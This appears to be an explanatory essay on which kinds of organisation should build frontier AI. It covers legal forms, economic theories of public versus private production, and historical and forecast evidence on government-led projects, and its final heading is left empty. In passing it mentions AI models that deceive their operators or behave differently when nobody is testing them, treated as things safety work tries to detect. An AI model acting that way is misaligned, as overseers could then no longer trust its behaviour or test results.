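# Who Should Build Frontier AI: Companies, Governments and Nonprofits

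## The kinds of organisation that build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. As of late 2026, commercial companies, most of them in the United States and China, train nearly all of these models. A nonprofit appoints the directors of one leading developer, OpenAI, and a trust elects most of the directors of another, Anthropic. Governments buy the models, test some of them before release and have occasionally restricted them. Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole, and people disagree about what should replace it, if anything. Proposals range from leaving the companies alone to a single government project as secret as a weapons laboratory.

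### Models, weights and the cost of training

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text or actions. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. The weights start out random. In training, the program predicts the next token (a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word), compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers then train it further by rewarding useful answers and completed tasks, such as code that runs.

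The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission. A thief who copies the weights has therefore stolen the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download, nobody can recall it.

Training a frontier model is expensive because it takes so many operations. As a rule of thumb, the first and largest stage takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights used in each step and D is the number of tokens. If N is one trillion and D is 20 trillion, the run needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which in practice runs at perhaps 40% of that, would take some 9,500 years. A hundred thousand such chips would take five weeks, and at tens of thousands of dollars each they cost billions, not counting buildings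 or electricity. Experiments, failed runs, wages and the computing that serves customers add to this and can cost more than the final run.

Developers now commit even larger sums. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, but revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter, so the comparison will probably soon be out of date. Any organisation that wants to take over the training needs money on roughly this scale.

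Two further terms describe what the money buys. A general-purpose technology improves over time and spreads across most of the economy, as electricity and the computer did. Frontier models seem to fit this definition, since the same weights can draft a contract, write software and tutor a child. A dual-use technology has both beneficial civil uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Anthropic's Mythos model, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses, is a clear example. It is good at finding flaws in software, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By early June 2026, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using the same model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

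### Seven jobs

The question of who should "build" frontier AI combines at least seven separate jobs: paying for training, training the model, holding its weights, testing it, deciding on its release, operating it, and overseeing the rest.

Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) that OpenAI has raised money from large technology firms, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and mutual funds. Venture capital, the usual source of money for a young company, could not cover OpenAI's $39 billion loss in 2025. Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers or rivals. In November 2026, Alphabet and Microsoft, which both sell their own AI, joined four chip companies in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares.

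Developers' own staff train the models, often on computers rented from another company. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX owns a competing AI developer. When a model runs in a cloud company's data centre, that company also has partial custody of the weights.

Developers test their own models, and outsiders test some of them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary way for developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before release.

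For years, companies decided when to release their own models, but it is now less clear who decides. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, fit for release when the US government directed a temporary restriction on it in June 2026. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, had reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review concluded that developers, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House had improvised the decision between them, and that nobody could identify a settled authority.

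Operating a model means running it for users from day to day. The developer, a cloud company, or a customer with its own secure network may do this, and with an open-weight model it could be anyone. Boards, regulators, legislatures and courts provide oversight, to the extent that they can find out what is happening.

Separating the jobs clears up some of the argument over nationalisation, the transfer of a private company, or of control over it, to the state. The Cairo Review argues that the word covers several distinct powers: custody of the weights, authority over release, rules on access, and the final decision when the parties disagree. A government can take one of these powers without taking the others or any shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority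 for the same company unless firm barriers separate the offices responsible for each role.

### Owning, controlling and overseeing

Ownership, control and oversight of a company are easy to confuse. Owners have a claim on its surplus. Those with control have the right to decide whatever law and contracts leave open, such as whether to train or release a model. Overseers can inspect the company, and sometimes stop or punish it, but they don't run it.

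In a company with one vote per share, shareholders have control in proportion to their ownership. Many technology companies have changed this by issuing a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90, with one vote each, the founder owns a tenth of the company but outvotes everybody else by 100 to 90. SpaceX uses the same ten-to-one ratio of votes per share. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offered its shares to the public, put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82%, enough to elect the whole board.

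Control can also go to people with no financial claim. One special share lets Anthropic's trust elect a majority of the board, and another gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Neither share carries any right to profits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

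### The legal forms

The forms that a developer might take differ in who receives the surplus, who appoints the people in charge, and who can sue or dismiss them.

In an ordinary company the surplus belongs to the shareholders. They elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, and they can vote the directors out or sue them for neglecting their duties. The power to sue matters most when a company is up for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

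A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is still a for-profit company. Shareholders receive the surplus, and they elect the directors unless the charter gives that power to someone else. The directors, however, have a broader duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that under Delaware law they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Had Twitter been a PBC, its directors would have had a lawful reason to consider more than the price. But only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and they must hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. That is a low threshold for investors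 in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and it may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to those who control it. The sitting directors of an American nonprofit commonly choose their successors, so the state's attorney general is the main outsider who can take them to court for abandoning the charitable purpose. This power has some effect in practice. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the organisation spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit may also own or control a company, which can then sell shares to investors.

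Government agencies and laboratories get most of their money from the legislature and normally return any surplus to the treasury. Politicians or senior officials appoint the head and can usually dismiss them. Citizens can vote against the government, or ask a court whether the agency exceeded its powers, but they cannot sue over a poor return on their money. Some cases are mixed. For example, the US Department of Energy owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but a contractor runs it.

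A consortium is more an agreement than a legal form. Several companies, universities or states pool money and staff under a contract or treaty, which sets each member's share of the results, its seats on the governing body and its right to leave. The answers to the three questions therefore depend on how the agreement is written, and a member with a grievance may have no remedy beyond what it provides.

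### Who builds what in late 2026

| Developer | What it builds | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | PBC under a nonprofit; not listed | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Claude models | PBC; listed November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven; the founders hold 50.1% of votes for the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders; two founders hold about half the votes |
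| Meta | Models behind its Meta AI assistant | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Grok models | Ordinary company; listed June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 82% of votes |
| Amazon | Models sold through its cloud service | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders, one vote per share |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral models, many open-weight | Ordinary company | Shareholders, including the founders |
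| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (China) | DeepSeek and Kimi models, largely open-weight | Ordinary companies | Founders and investors |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen models, many open-weight | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; a partnership of managers nominates most candidates |
| Allen Institute for AI (US) | OLMo open-weight models | Nonprofit | No shareholders; a charitable board governs |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus open-weight model | Consortium of public universities and a national computing centre | The member institutions, under public law |

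Some of these entries are recent and may not last. xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a listed company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

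A Chinese developer's legal form is a poor guide to who controls it. The Cairo Review describes the developers as private and quasi-private firms that the state steers without owning, through model registration rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance. The authorities could seize a laboratory, but they would risk losing the engineers and commercial drive that made it valuable.

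The last two rows show public AI, meaning models or computing that public or nonprofit bodies provide as a public service. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir use the term more broadly in *Policy 101*, to include utility-style regulation of private companies. They object that a few private companies dominate frontier development even though it rests on decades of publicly funded research. Neither the Allen Institute nor the Swiss consortium trains models that match the leading companies' best. Governments elsewhere mostly support private developers instead. India, for example, gives domestic companies public money and computing, and Kalash notes reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

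Deciding which kind of body should do each of the seven jobs is easier than determining whether the jobs would stay separate. Funders usually want votes. Whoever holds the weights can operate the model, even if someone else decides whether to release it. A government that depends on a model for its own intelligence work has a reason to keep it running that a neutral regulator would lack. But funding does not always bring control. In November 2026, investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic shares that cannot outvote either the founders or the trust.

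## Economic theories of who should produce what

Economists usually start from the case in which competing companies produce something well. In that case, buyers can judge what they are getting, contracts cover everything that matters, and nobody outside the deal is affected. Each theory of why a university, a charity or a state should be the producer instead starts from a case in which one of these conditions fails. The four theories below come from work on industrial laboratories, universities, nursing homes and prisons. All of them predate today's AI companies, so a theory that is right about its own subject may still fit frontier AI badly.

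### Research that its owner cannot sell

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) observes that basic research often proves useful in unexpected places. A company that funds it profits only from uses that fall within its own business and that it can keep from rivals. It therefore stops spending when another dollar would return less than a dollar to the company, even though it would still return more than a dollar to society. Nelson inferred that if universities can do the work at no greater cost, the fact that companies do some basic research is evidence that the country should spend more on it.

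Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why companies underinvest in research of all kinds. One is that research is risky, and insurers can't fully cover its failure because a fully insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. A large company can insure itself by running many projects, but only if each is small compared with the company's revenue.

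Research results are also hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. The first customer can copy it and undercut the seller. Patents help, but competitors can still learn some of what went into a product by studying it, and employees take what they know to their next employer.

Arrow's last reason is that information costs almost nothing to reuse. Its ideal price is therefore close to zero, but at that price nobody would fund the research. To make a profit, the inventor has to charge more, and some people who could have used the information go without it.

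These problems are most severe for basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research. Suppose someone discovers that a metal resists heat, and this prompts a second inventor to test chemically similar metals. The second inventor has used the discovery, but no workable patent law would make him pay for it. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body whose decisions don't depend on profit and loss, would have to finance research. He suggested contracting the work out to companies, institutes and individual researchers, and did not conclude that government should carry it out itself.

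Nelson later reviewed his own paper in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*. He thought most of it had held up, except that companies had proved able to patent some basic results. He saw this as a problem because later inventors do better when those results are public.

The theory looks wrong as a prediction of total spending on frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending many times its yearly revenue. One reason is that developers avoid the difficulty of selling information by keeping the weights private and selling only the model's answers. A customer can try a model cheaply before paying for much use of it, and still doesn't have a copy after a year. The leaks that Arrow described do occur, however. For example, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) recounts that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

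The theory is better at predicting what companies spend money on. It predicts that they will spend heavily on abilities they can charge for and too little on knowledge that helps everyone, such as ways to measure dangerous abilities or to detect a model that deceives its operators. Rivals can use a published method for free, but keeping it secret leaves their models less safe than they could be. Developers do pay for some of this work because a model that ignores instructions sells badly, so the shortfall should be worst where customers wouldn't notice the harm. This is a good argument for publicly funding safety research, but it has little bearing on who should train the models or hold the weights.

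Arrow also compared the incentives of a monopolist with those of an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and a major invention would raise this to 150. The monopolist gains only 50 by inventing, because it already earned 100, while the outside inventor could collect the whole 150 in royalties. Merging the leading AI developers into one company would weaken the motive to innovate in the same way, which is good or bad depending on one's view of racing between developers.

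C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described what happens when the state takes over the risk in a comment printed with Arrow's chapter. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the army flew them against each other and gave the winner a production contract. By about 1960 a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and no company would take that risk. The Air Force therefore chose between paper designs, whose makers had strong reasons to be optimistic, and then paid the winner's costs. With no competitor left, it had to supervise the company closely. Frontier AI developers still work more like the prewar aircraft makers, because their investors bear the risk, even though it is larger than the risks Hitch thought had ended the old system.

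### Freedom early, direction later

Underinvestment does not explain why universities should do the research, because public money can go to a company as easily as to a university. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein offered an explanation in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008). They set aside the problem of capturing value and asked who decides what a scientist works on.

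In their model, an idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product worth V. At each stage, a scientist who works on the useful line succeeds with probability p; otherwise the idea goes no further. Scientists like to choose their own problems, and at a university, where they can, each picks the useful line with probability α. A company can order scientists to work on the useful line, but they foresee this and ask for higher pay. If a scientist needs z in extra pay to make up for working on a problem they would not have chosen, and the chance of that is 1 − α, the company pays (1 − α)z extra.

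A company therefore gets more useful work but pays a higher wage. It raises the chance that someone works on the useful line by 1 − α, which is worth (1 − α)p times the value of reaching the next stage, and it pays (1 − α)z more in wages. A company therefore does better than a university when p times the value of the next stage exceeds z. The value of an idea rises as it approaches the market, so early stages suit universities and later ones suit companies.

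Suppose an idea must pass through three stages, each with an even chance of success, to become a product worth 32. A university scientist costs 1 and chooses the useful line three times in four. A company scientist costs 2, because z is 4. Working backwards, the last stage is worth 14 in a company (half of 32, minus 2) and 11 in a university. The middle stage is worth 5 in a company and 4.25 in a university. The first stage, however, is worth only 0.5 in a company and 0.875 in a university. A company that took over the idea at the start would waste money directing scientists whose work was still far from yielding a product.

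A company could promise its scientists freedom and save on wages, but it would be tempted to break the promise as soon as one line of work looked profitable. The university's advantage is that it can't easily break such a promise.

The history of AI only partly fits the theory. Universities worked on neural networks for decades when few companies saw a use for them, and companies took over as products came into view. But Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. The cost of computing is a bigger problem for the theory, which treats the scientist's time as the only input that varies. Many experiments on frontier models need computing that no university can afford, and even a scientist with complete freedom cannot do the early research without chips. The theory does give a reason to keep some AI research away from anyone with a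 product to ship, perhaps with computing that the state provides.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) attributes the presence of nonprofits in markets where companies also sell services to contract failure, meaning that buyers cannot compare what is on offer, agree on terms and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. In nursing homes, his standard case, residents may be too frail to judge their care or to leave, and an insurer often pays. A profit-seeking owner can skimp on care and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers can't keep them, so they gain less by skimping, and families have some reason to trust them. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits would probably be less efficient, but thought the reassurance was sometimes worth the loss.

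American hospitals seem to support his theory. Only 1,214 of 6,093 are for-profit, according to figures in Hwang and Lund. But the same article lists many nonprofit owners in trades where buyers can easily judge the goods. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and foundations also control IKEA and the brewer Carlsberg. Hwang and Lund suggest that a clear purpose can motivate staff and restrain managers, partly filling the role that shareholders play in other firms. This would explain how such firms survive without shareholder control, but a theory that covers both hospitals and breweries gives less guidance on who should build AI.

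Critics have also attacked the mechanism itself. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that it works for donors, who pay for a service that someone else receives, but confuses matters when applied to customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) makes the more damaging objection that managers who cannot take home a surplus still have a reason to cheat, because poor service takes less effort. Dishonest providers can also adopt the nonprofit form, so buyers learn very little from it. This objection seems right but limited, because a manager who can keep the million dollars saved by skimping on security is more tempted to do so than one who gains only shorter hours.

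The theory of contract failure applies to some qualities of frontier AI but not others. A software company can try two AI models on its own code and see which does better, so there is no contract failure over coding performance. But the company can't easily check whether the developer ran the safety tests it described, how well the developer guards the model's weights, or whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. On these points, customers are in a similar position to families with a relative in a nursing home.

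The legal forms in use fit Hansmann's remedy less well. Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a nonprofit enterprise because of its trust. But in Hansmann's account, a nonprofit is trustworthy because it cannot distribute profit, and a company under a trust or a nonprofit parent can still pay its investors. The trustees have no financial reason to cheat, but shareholders and managers who own shares do. The remedy therefore depends on whether the trustees can find out what the company is doing and act on it. This makes OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, a test of the theory.

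Contract failure also concerns harm to the buyer. A customer who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers harms the hospital, but may be entirely satisfied with the model's quality.

### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a state should run a service itself and when it should hire a company, with prisons as their main example. They argued that if a contract could specify everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the state could set the same terms for a public warden or a private contractor and get the same prison. Ownership matters because contracts have gaps, and the owner decides what happens in them. They noted that one can also view regulation as an incomplete contract, which makes their model relevant to a company that the state regulates but does not hire.

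A manager runs a facility for a fixed price and can put effort into cutting costs and improving quality. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Quality effort i produces an improvement worth β(i) after its extra cost. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The government and the manager can both see the results, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract has to leave them out. When an improvement needs both sides' agreement, they bargain and split the gain equally.

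Society gains c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i, which is largest when the last unit of each kind of effort produces exactly as much value as it costs.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anybody. He keeps all of c(e), and the government bears all of b(e). He will improve quality only for a higher price, which he has to negotiate, and the negotiation gives him half of β(i). He therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

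A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace him and still use some of his ideas. Let λ be the fraction of the gains that depends on keeping him, so that λ = 1 if he is irreplaceable. He bargains over that fraction and gets half, so he maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

Writing c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ likewise, the conditions are:

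| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner ignores the harm b′, so he cuts costs too much. He also does too little to improve quality, because he gets only half the benefit. The public manager considers the harm, since he has to bargain with an official who cares about it, but he keeps so little of any gain that he does too little both to cut costs and to improve quality. Costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

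### A worked example

Let c = 4√e, b = θ√e and β = 4√i, and let the public manager keep a quarter of the gains, so that λ = ½. The number θ measures the damage: a cut that saves $4 does θ dollars of harm. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm never grows more slowly as effort rises, which is not true of θ√e, but the conditions still give the right answer as long as θ is below 4.)

The private owner cuts costs until c′ = 2/√e = 1, so e = 4. This saves 8, does harm of 2θ and takes 4 in effort, for a net gain to society of 4 − 2θ. He invests in quality until ½ × 2/√i = 1, so i = 1. This produces a benefit of 4 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 3. The total surplus is 7 − 2θ.

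The public manager chooses e so that ¼ × (4 − θ)/(2√e) = 1, which gives √e = (4 − θ)/8. The saving minus the harm is then (4 − θ)²/8 and the effort costs (4 − θ)²/64, so the net gain is (7/64)(4 − θ)². For quality, ¼ × 2/√i = 1 gives i = ¼, which produces a benefit of 2 at a cost of 0.25, a net gain of 1.75. The total net gain is (7/64)(4 − θ)² + 1.75.

| Damage θ | Private surplus | Public surplus | Best possible | Quality change, private | Quality change, public |
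|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 | −2.0 | +1.6 |

When θ = 1, the private owner is better even on quality, because his improvements outweigh the damage from his cuts. The two arrangements perform about equally well near θ = 2.5. At θ = 3, public ownership is better because a public manager with little to gain does little damage, but it still produces less than half of the possible surplus.

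The value of θ at which public ownership overtakes private depends heavily on λ. It is 1.33 if the public manager is irreplaceable and so keeps half the gains. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that the original model assumes, without explaining why, that the state can replace its managers more easily. It attributes their weak incentives to the state's greater willingness to cover losses. On either account, a government laboratory would have to let its best people gain from their work if it wanted to compete. Frontier researchers are scarce, which should give them bargaining power, but only if public pay rules allow the state to bargain.

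### Frontier AI between weapons and armies

Prisons illustrate the gaps a contract can leave. Many of the American Correctional Association's 463 prison standards require a written policy on some subject without specifying what it should contain, and the rules on the use of force are vague. Private prisons cost about 10% less than public ones, mostly because they pay lower wages. In a Tennessee comparison that Hart and colleagues report, a private prison recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two public prisons, though the prisons may have counted differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the company had hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. The company had broken some terms of its contract, and the immigration service had done too little to enforce them.

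A contract for an AI model can specify price, speed, reliability and scores on a known test. It is much harder to specify that the model must not help with an attack nobody has thought of yet, or that the developer must stop training if the results look worrying. A promise to publish and follow a safety policy is much like the prison standards, because its value depends mostly on the policy's content and the good faith of the people applying it. Cutting the testing period by two weeks saves the developer money immediately, while any harm falls mainly on others. So θ is probably high for safety.

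Hart and colleagues show that large harm is not enough to make public ownership clearly better. Either innovation in quality must also matter little, or public employees must have incentives about as strong as private ones. Innovation in frontier AI matters a great deal to both safety and usefulness, and public employees seldom have incentives that strong. For frontier AI, the answer therefore depends on how large these effects are, which nobody has measured.

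The damage could also exceed the saving. The paper assumes it won't, while acknowledging that it could. That assumption may be reasonable for a prison, but it probably isn't for a developer that could save a few million dollars on guarding its weights and then lose the weights to a hostile state.

The paper shows that when customers can judge quality, competition gives a private supplier exactly the right incentives, because it loses sales if it makes harmful cuts. The paper favours private schools paid for with vouchers for this reason. Its case for private hospitals is more tentative, because patients often can't tell good care from bad. Competition between AI developers should therefore improve what customers notice and do little for the quality they can't judge. It may even draw effort away from precautions that bring in no sales.

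Weapons making and armies, two other cases in the paper, are closer to frontier AI than prisons are. The theory supports private weapons makers, because the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very valuable. It strongly supports keeping armies public. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could refuse to use them in an emergency unless it was paid, or threaten the country itself. A public general might try to do the same, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a company to break its contract, and by then it might be too late.

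Training a frontier AI model is like making a weapon, in that it is a technical task with measurable results. Keeping the trained model is more like keeping an army, because whoever holds the weights may have a capability that the state needs or fears, and circumstances will arise that no contract covers. On this theory, companies should do the training and the state should control custody and release, at least for the most dangerous models. This assumes that the two jobs can be separated, but the company that trains a model ordinarily has the weights first.

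### Harm outside the contract and governments with their own aims

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Arrow's theory deals with benefits that spill over to other inventors and users, and Hansmann's deals with protecting customers. The prison model covers harm to third parties, but only because it includes a government that counts their losses as its own, and that government represents one society. If an American AI model helps someone attack a power grid in Kenya, the victims are not customers, voters or parties to any contract. A public manager takes harm into account only because he has to bargain with an official who cares about it. For harm abroad that the official ignores, public ownership loses this advantage, but public managers still try less hard.

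Hart and colleagues also assume in their basic model that the government is benevolent, and they relax this assumption only briefly. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a bribe for a contract that guarantees it future profits, while nobody will pay much for a prison warden's job from which the next official can dismiss him. A politician who depends on public-sector unions will privatise too little. Both are easy to imagine in AI, where contracts are very large and a large government laboratory would bring jobs to a politician's district.

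A more serious worry than bribes and jobs is that a government may want an AI model in order to watch its critics or to fight a war that many of its citizens oppose. In the argument about nuclear weapons, the threat to the state comes from a company or a disloyal general, and public control helps because the government can dismiss anyone who disobeys. But if the order itself is the abuse, the government can use the same power to dismiss anyone who refuses to carry it out.

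## Who built earlier general-purpose and dual-use technologies

Economic theory gives reasons for both private and public ownership, and earlier technologies came from both companies and government projects. The US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bomb, while a company built the first laser. University staff built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, under a military contract, so it is hard to say whether the government or the university was in charge.

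### Thirty-five American innovations

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) covers 35 American innovations and records whether a government-led project built and acquired each one. The study, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, draws its cases from five classes of technology, each of which shares a feature with advanced AI.

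| Class | What qualifies | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Improve over time and spread across the economy | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | Have both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Feasible goals that a serious field was explicitly pursuing | 63% |
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US GDP at the time | 78% |
| Past AI | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

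A project counts as "government-led" only if the government decides whether and when development starts and stops, acquires the result, and is free to deploy it. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company released the model itself, the project would not count, because the government had not acquired the model. A project also would not count if the law required the company to hand over a copy of any militarily important model but officials had no say during training. A project could count even if company staff did all the work and the company kept a copy, as long as the government controlled development and acquired a model it was free to deploy. Most of the government-led projects in the data were consortia or contracts with private companies.

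Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out inventions that came wholly or partly from abroad, including the railway, the automobile, antibiotics and the Human Genome Project. This makes sense for a forecast about AI built in the United States, but it means the percentages show only how often the US government led the development of American inventions. Including the railway and the automobile, which private inventors developed, would have lowered the figure for general-purpose technologies.

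The five percentages are not independent, because the same innovation can belong to several classes. The atomic bomb, for example, was both an ambitious and an enormously expensive piece of engineering. The classes are also small. In a class of nine, changing the verdict on one case moves the percentage by eleven points.

A different list of technologies and test of control give a much lower number. *Will the US government control the first AGI* used an earlier list by Anderson-Samways that includes foreign inventions, and counted a technology as controlled by the US government if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. The government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies by this test, or 28%. (The fractions arise because some inventions had several developers.) The figure was 35% for technologies from the world wars and the Cold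 War, and 19% for those from other years. It was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars in today's economy and 24% for cheaper ones, but only eight projects were that expensive, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Both differences are in the expected direction, since governments have more reason to take charge in wartime and fewer rivals when a project is very expensive.

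### The forecast

Anderson-Samways and Delaney then held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They asked about an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test for this by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which was which. The participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system, assuming it is built in the United States by the end of 2035.

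The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%.

The participants divided the 34% between five forms that the project could take:

| Form | What happens | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
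|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | It need not pick one winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | The company already wants to build it and would gain funding | The government must pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in computing and talent |
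| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it | Officials would more likely wait for the finished model |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | It would be a quick response to an adversary's advance | Companies are already trying to build it |

If a government-led project does succeed, the participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it.

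During the workshop, participants saw the historical data and a statistical tool that let them choose a weight for each class. With equal weights, the tool gives a 59% probability of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but the group's final estimate was still 25 points below the tool's 59%.

They gave several reasons for expecting AI to differ from the older cases. Four thought the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had organised a project. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because it favours private enterprise or lacks the expertise. Three thought the government would more likely acquire a system that a company had already built. Others mentioned the cost, the decline in government-led projects since the Cold War, and the possibility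 that officials wouldn't notice this milestone.

These are good reasons to go below 59%, the estimate that weights megaprojects and past AI equally. Someone who thinks past AI is the best guide would start from 23%. But the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement, and discussion did little to settle it, since the participants' first estimates almost entirely predicted their last ones.

Some developments in 2026 make a government-led project look less likely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects faster progress, which would leave a government less time to act. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028 his estimate of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Private spending has also grown. Anthropic's spending commitments for the next twelve months come to about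 0.2% of US GDP, twice the threshold for a megaproject. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 0.3% of GDP at the time. Companies can now raise sums that once seemed to require a government, so the 78% figure for megaprojects is weaker evidence than it looks.

One participant had expected developers to pass the milestone without any government interest. That seems less plausible since officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June and arranged voluntary early access to new models. But neither step lets officials decide when training starts and stops, or gives them a finished model to deploy as they wish. Three participants predicted that the government would wait for a company to build the system, and the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is closer to that. So far, government involvement has grown mainly in ways that the strict definition excludes,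 so 34% now looks a little high.

The US government largely kept the dangerous uses of nuclear energy under control at home once civilians wanted the peaceful ones, but it failed to do the same with cryptography. We cannot learn whether a government could keep such control by counting who built a technology.

### How the nuclear boundary worked

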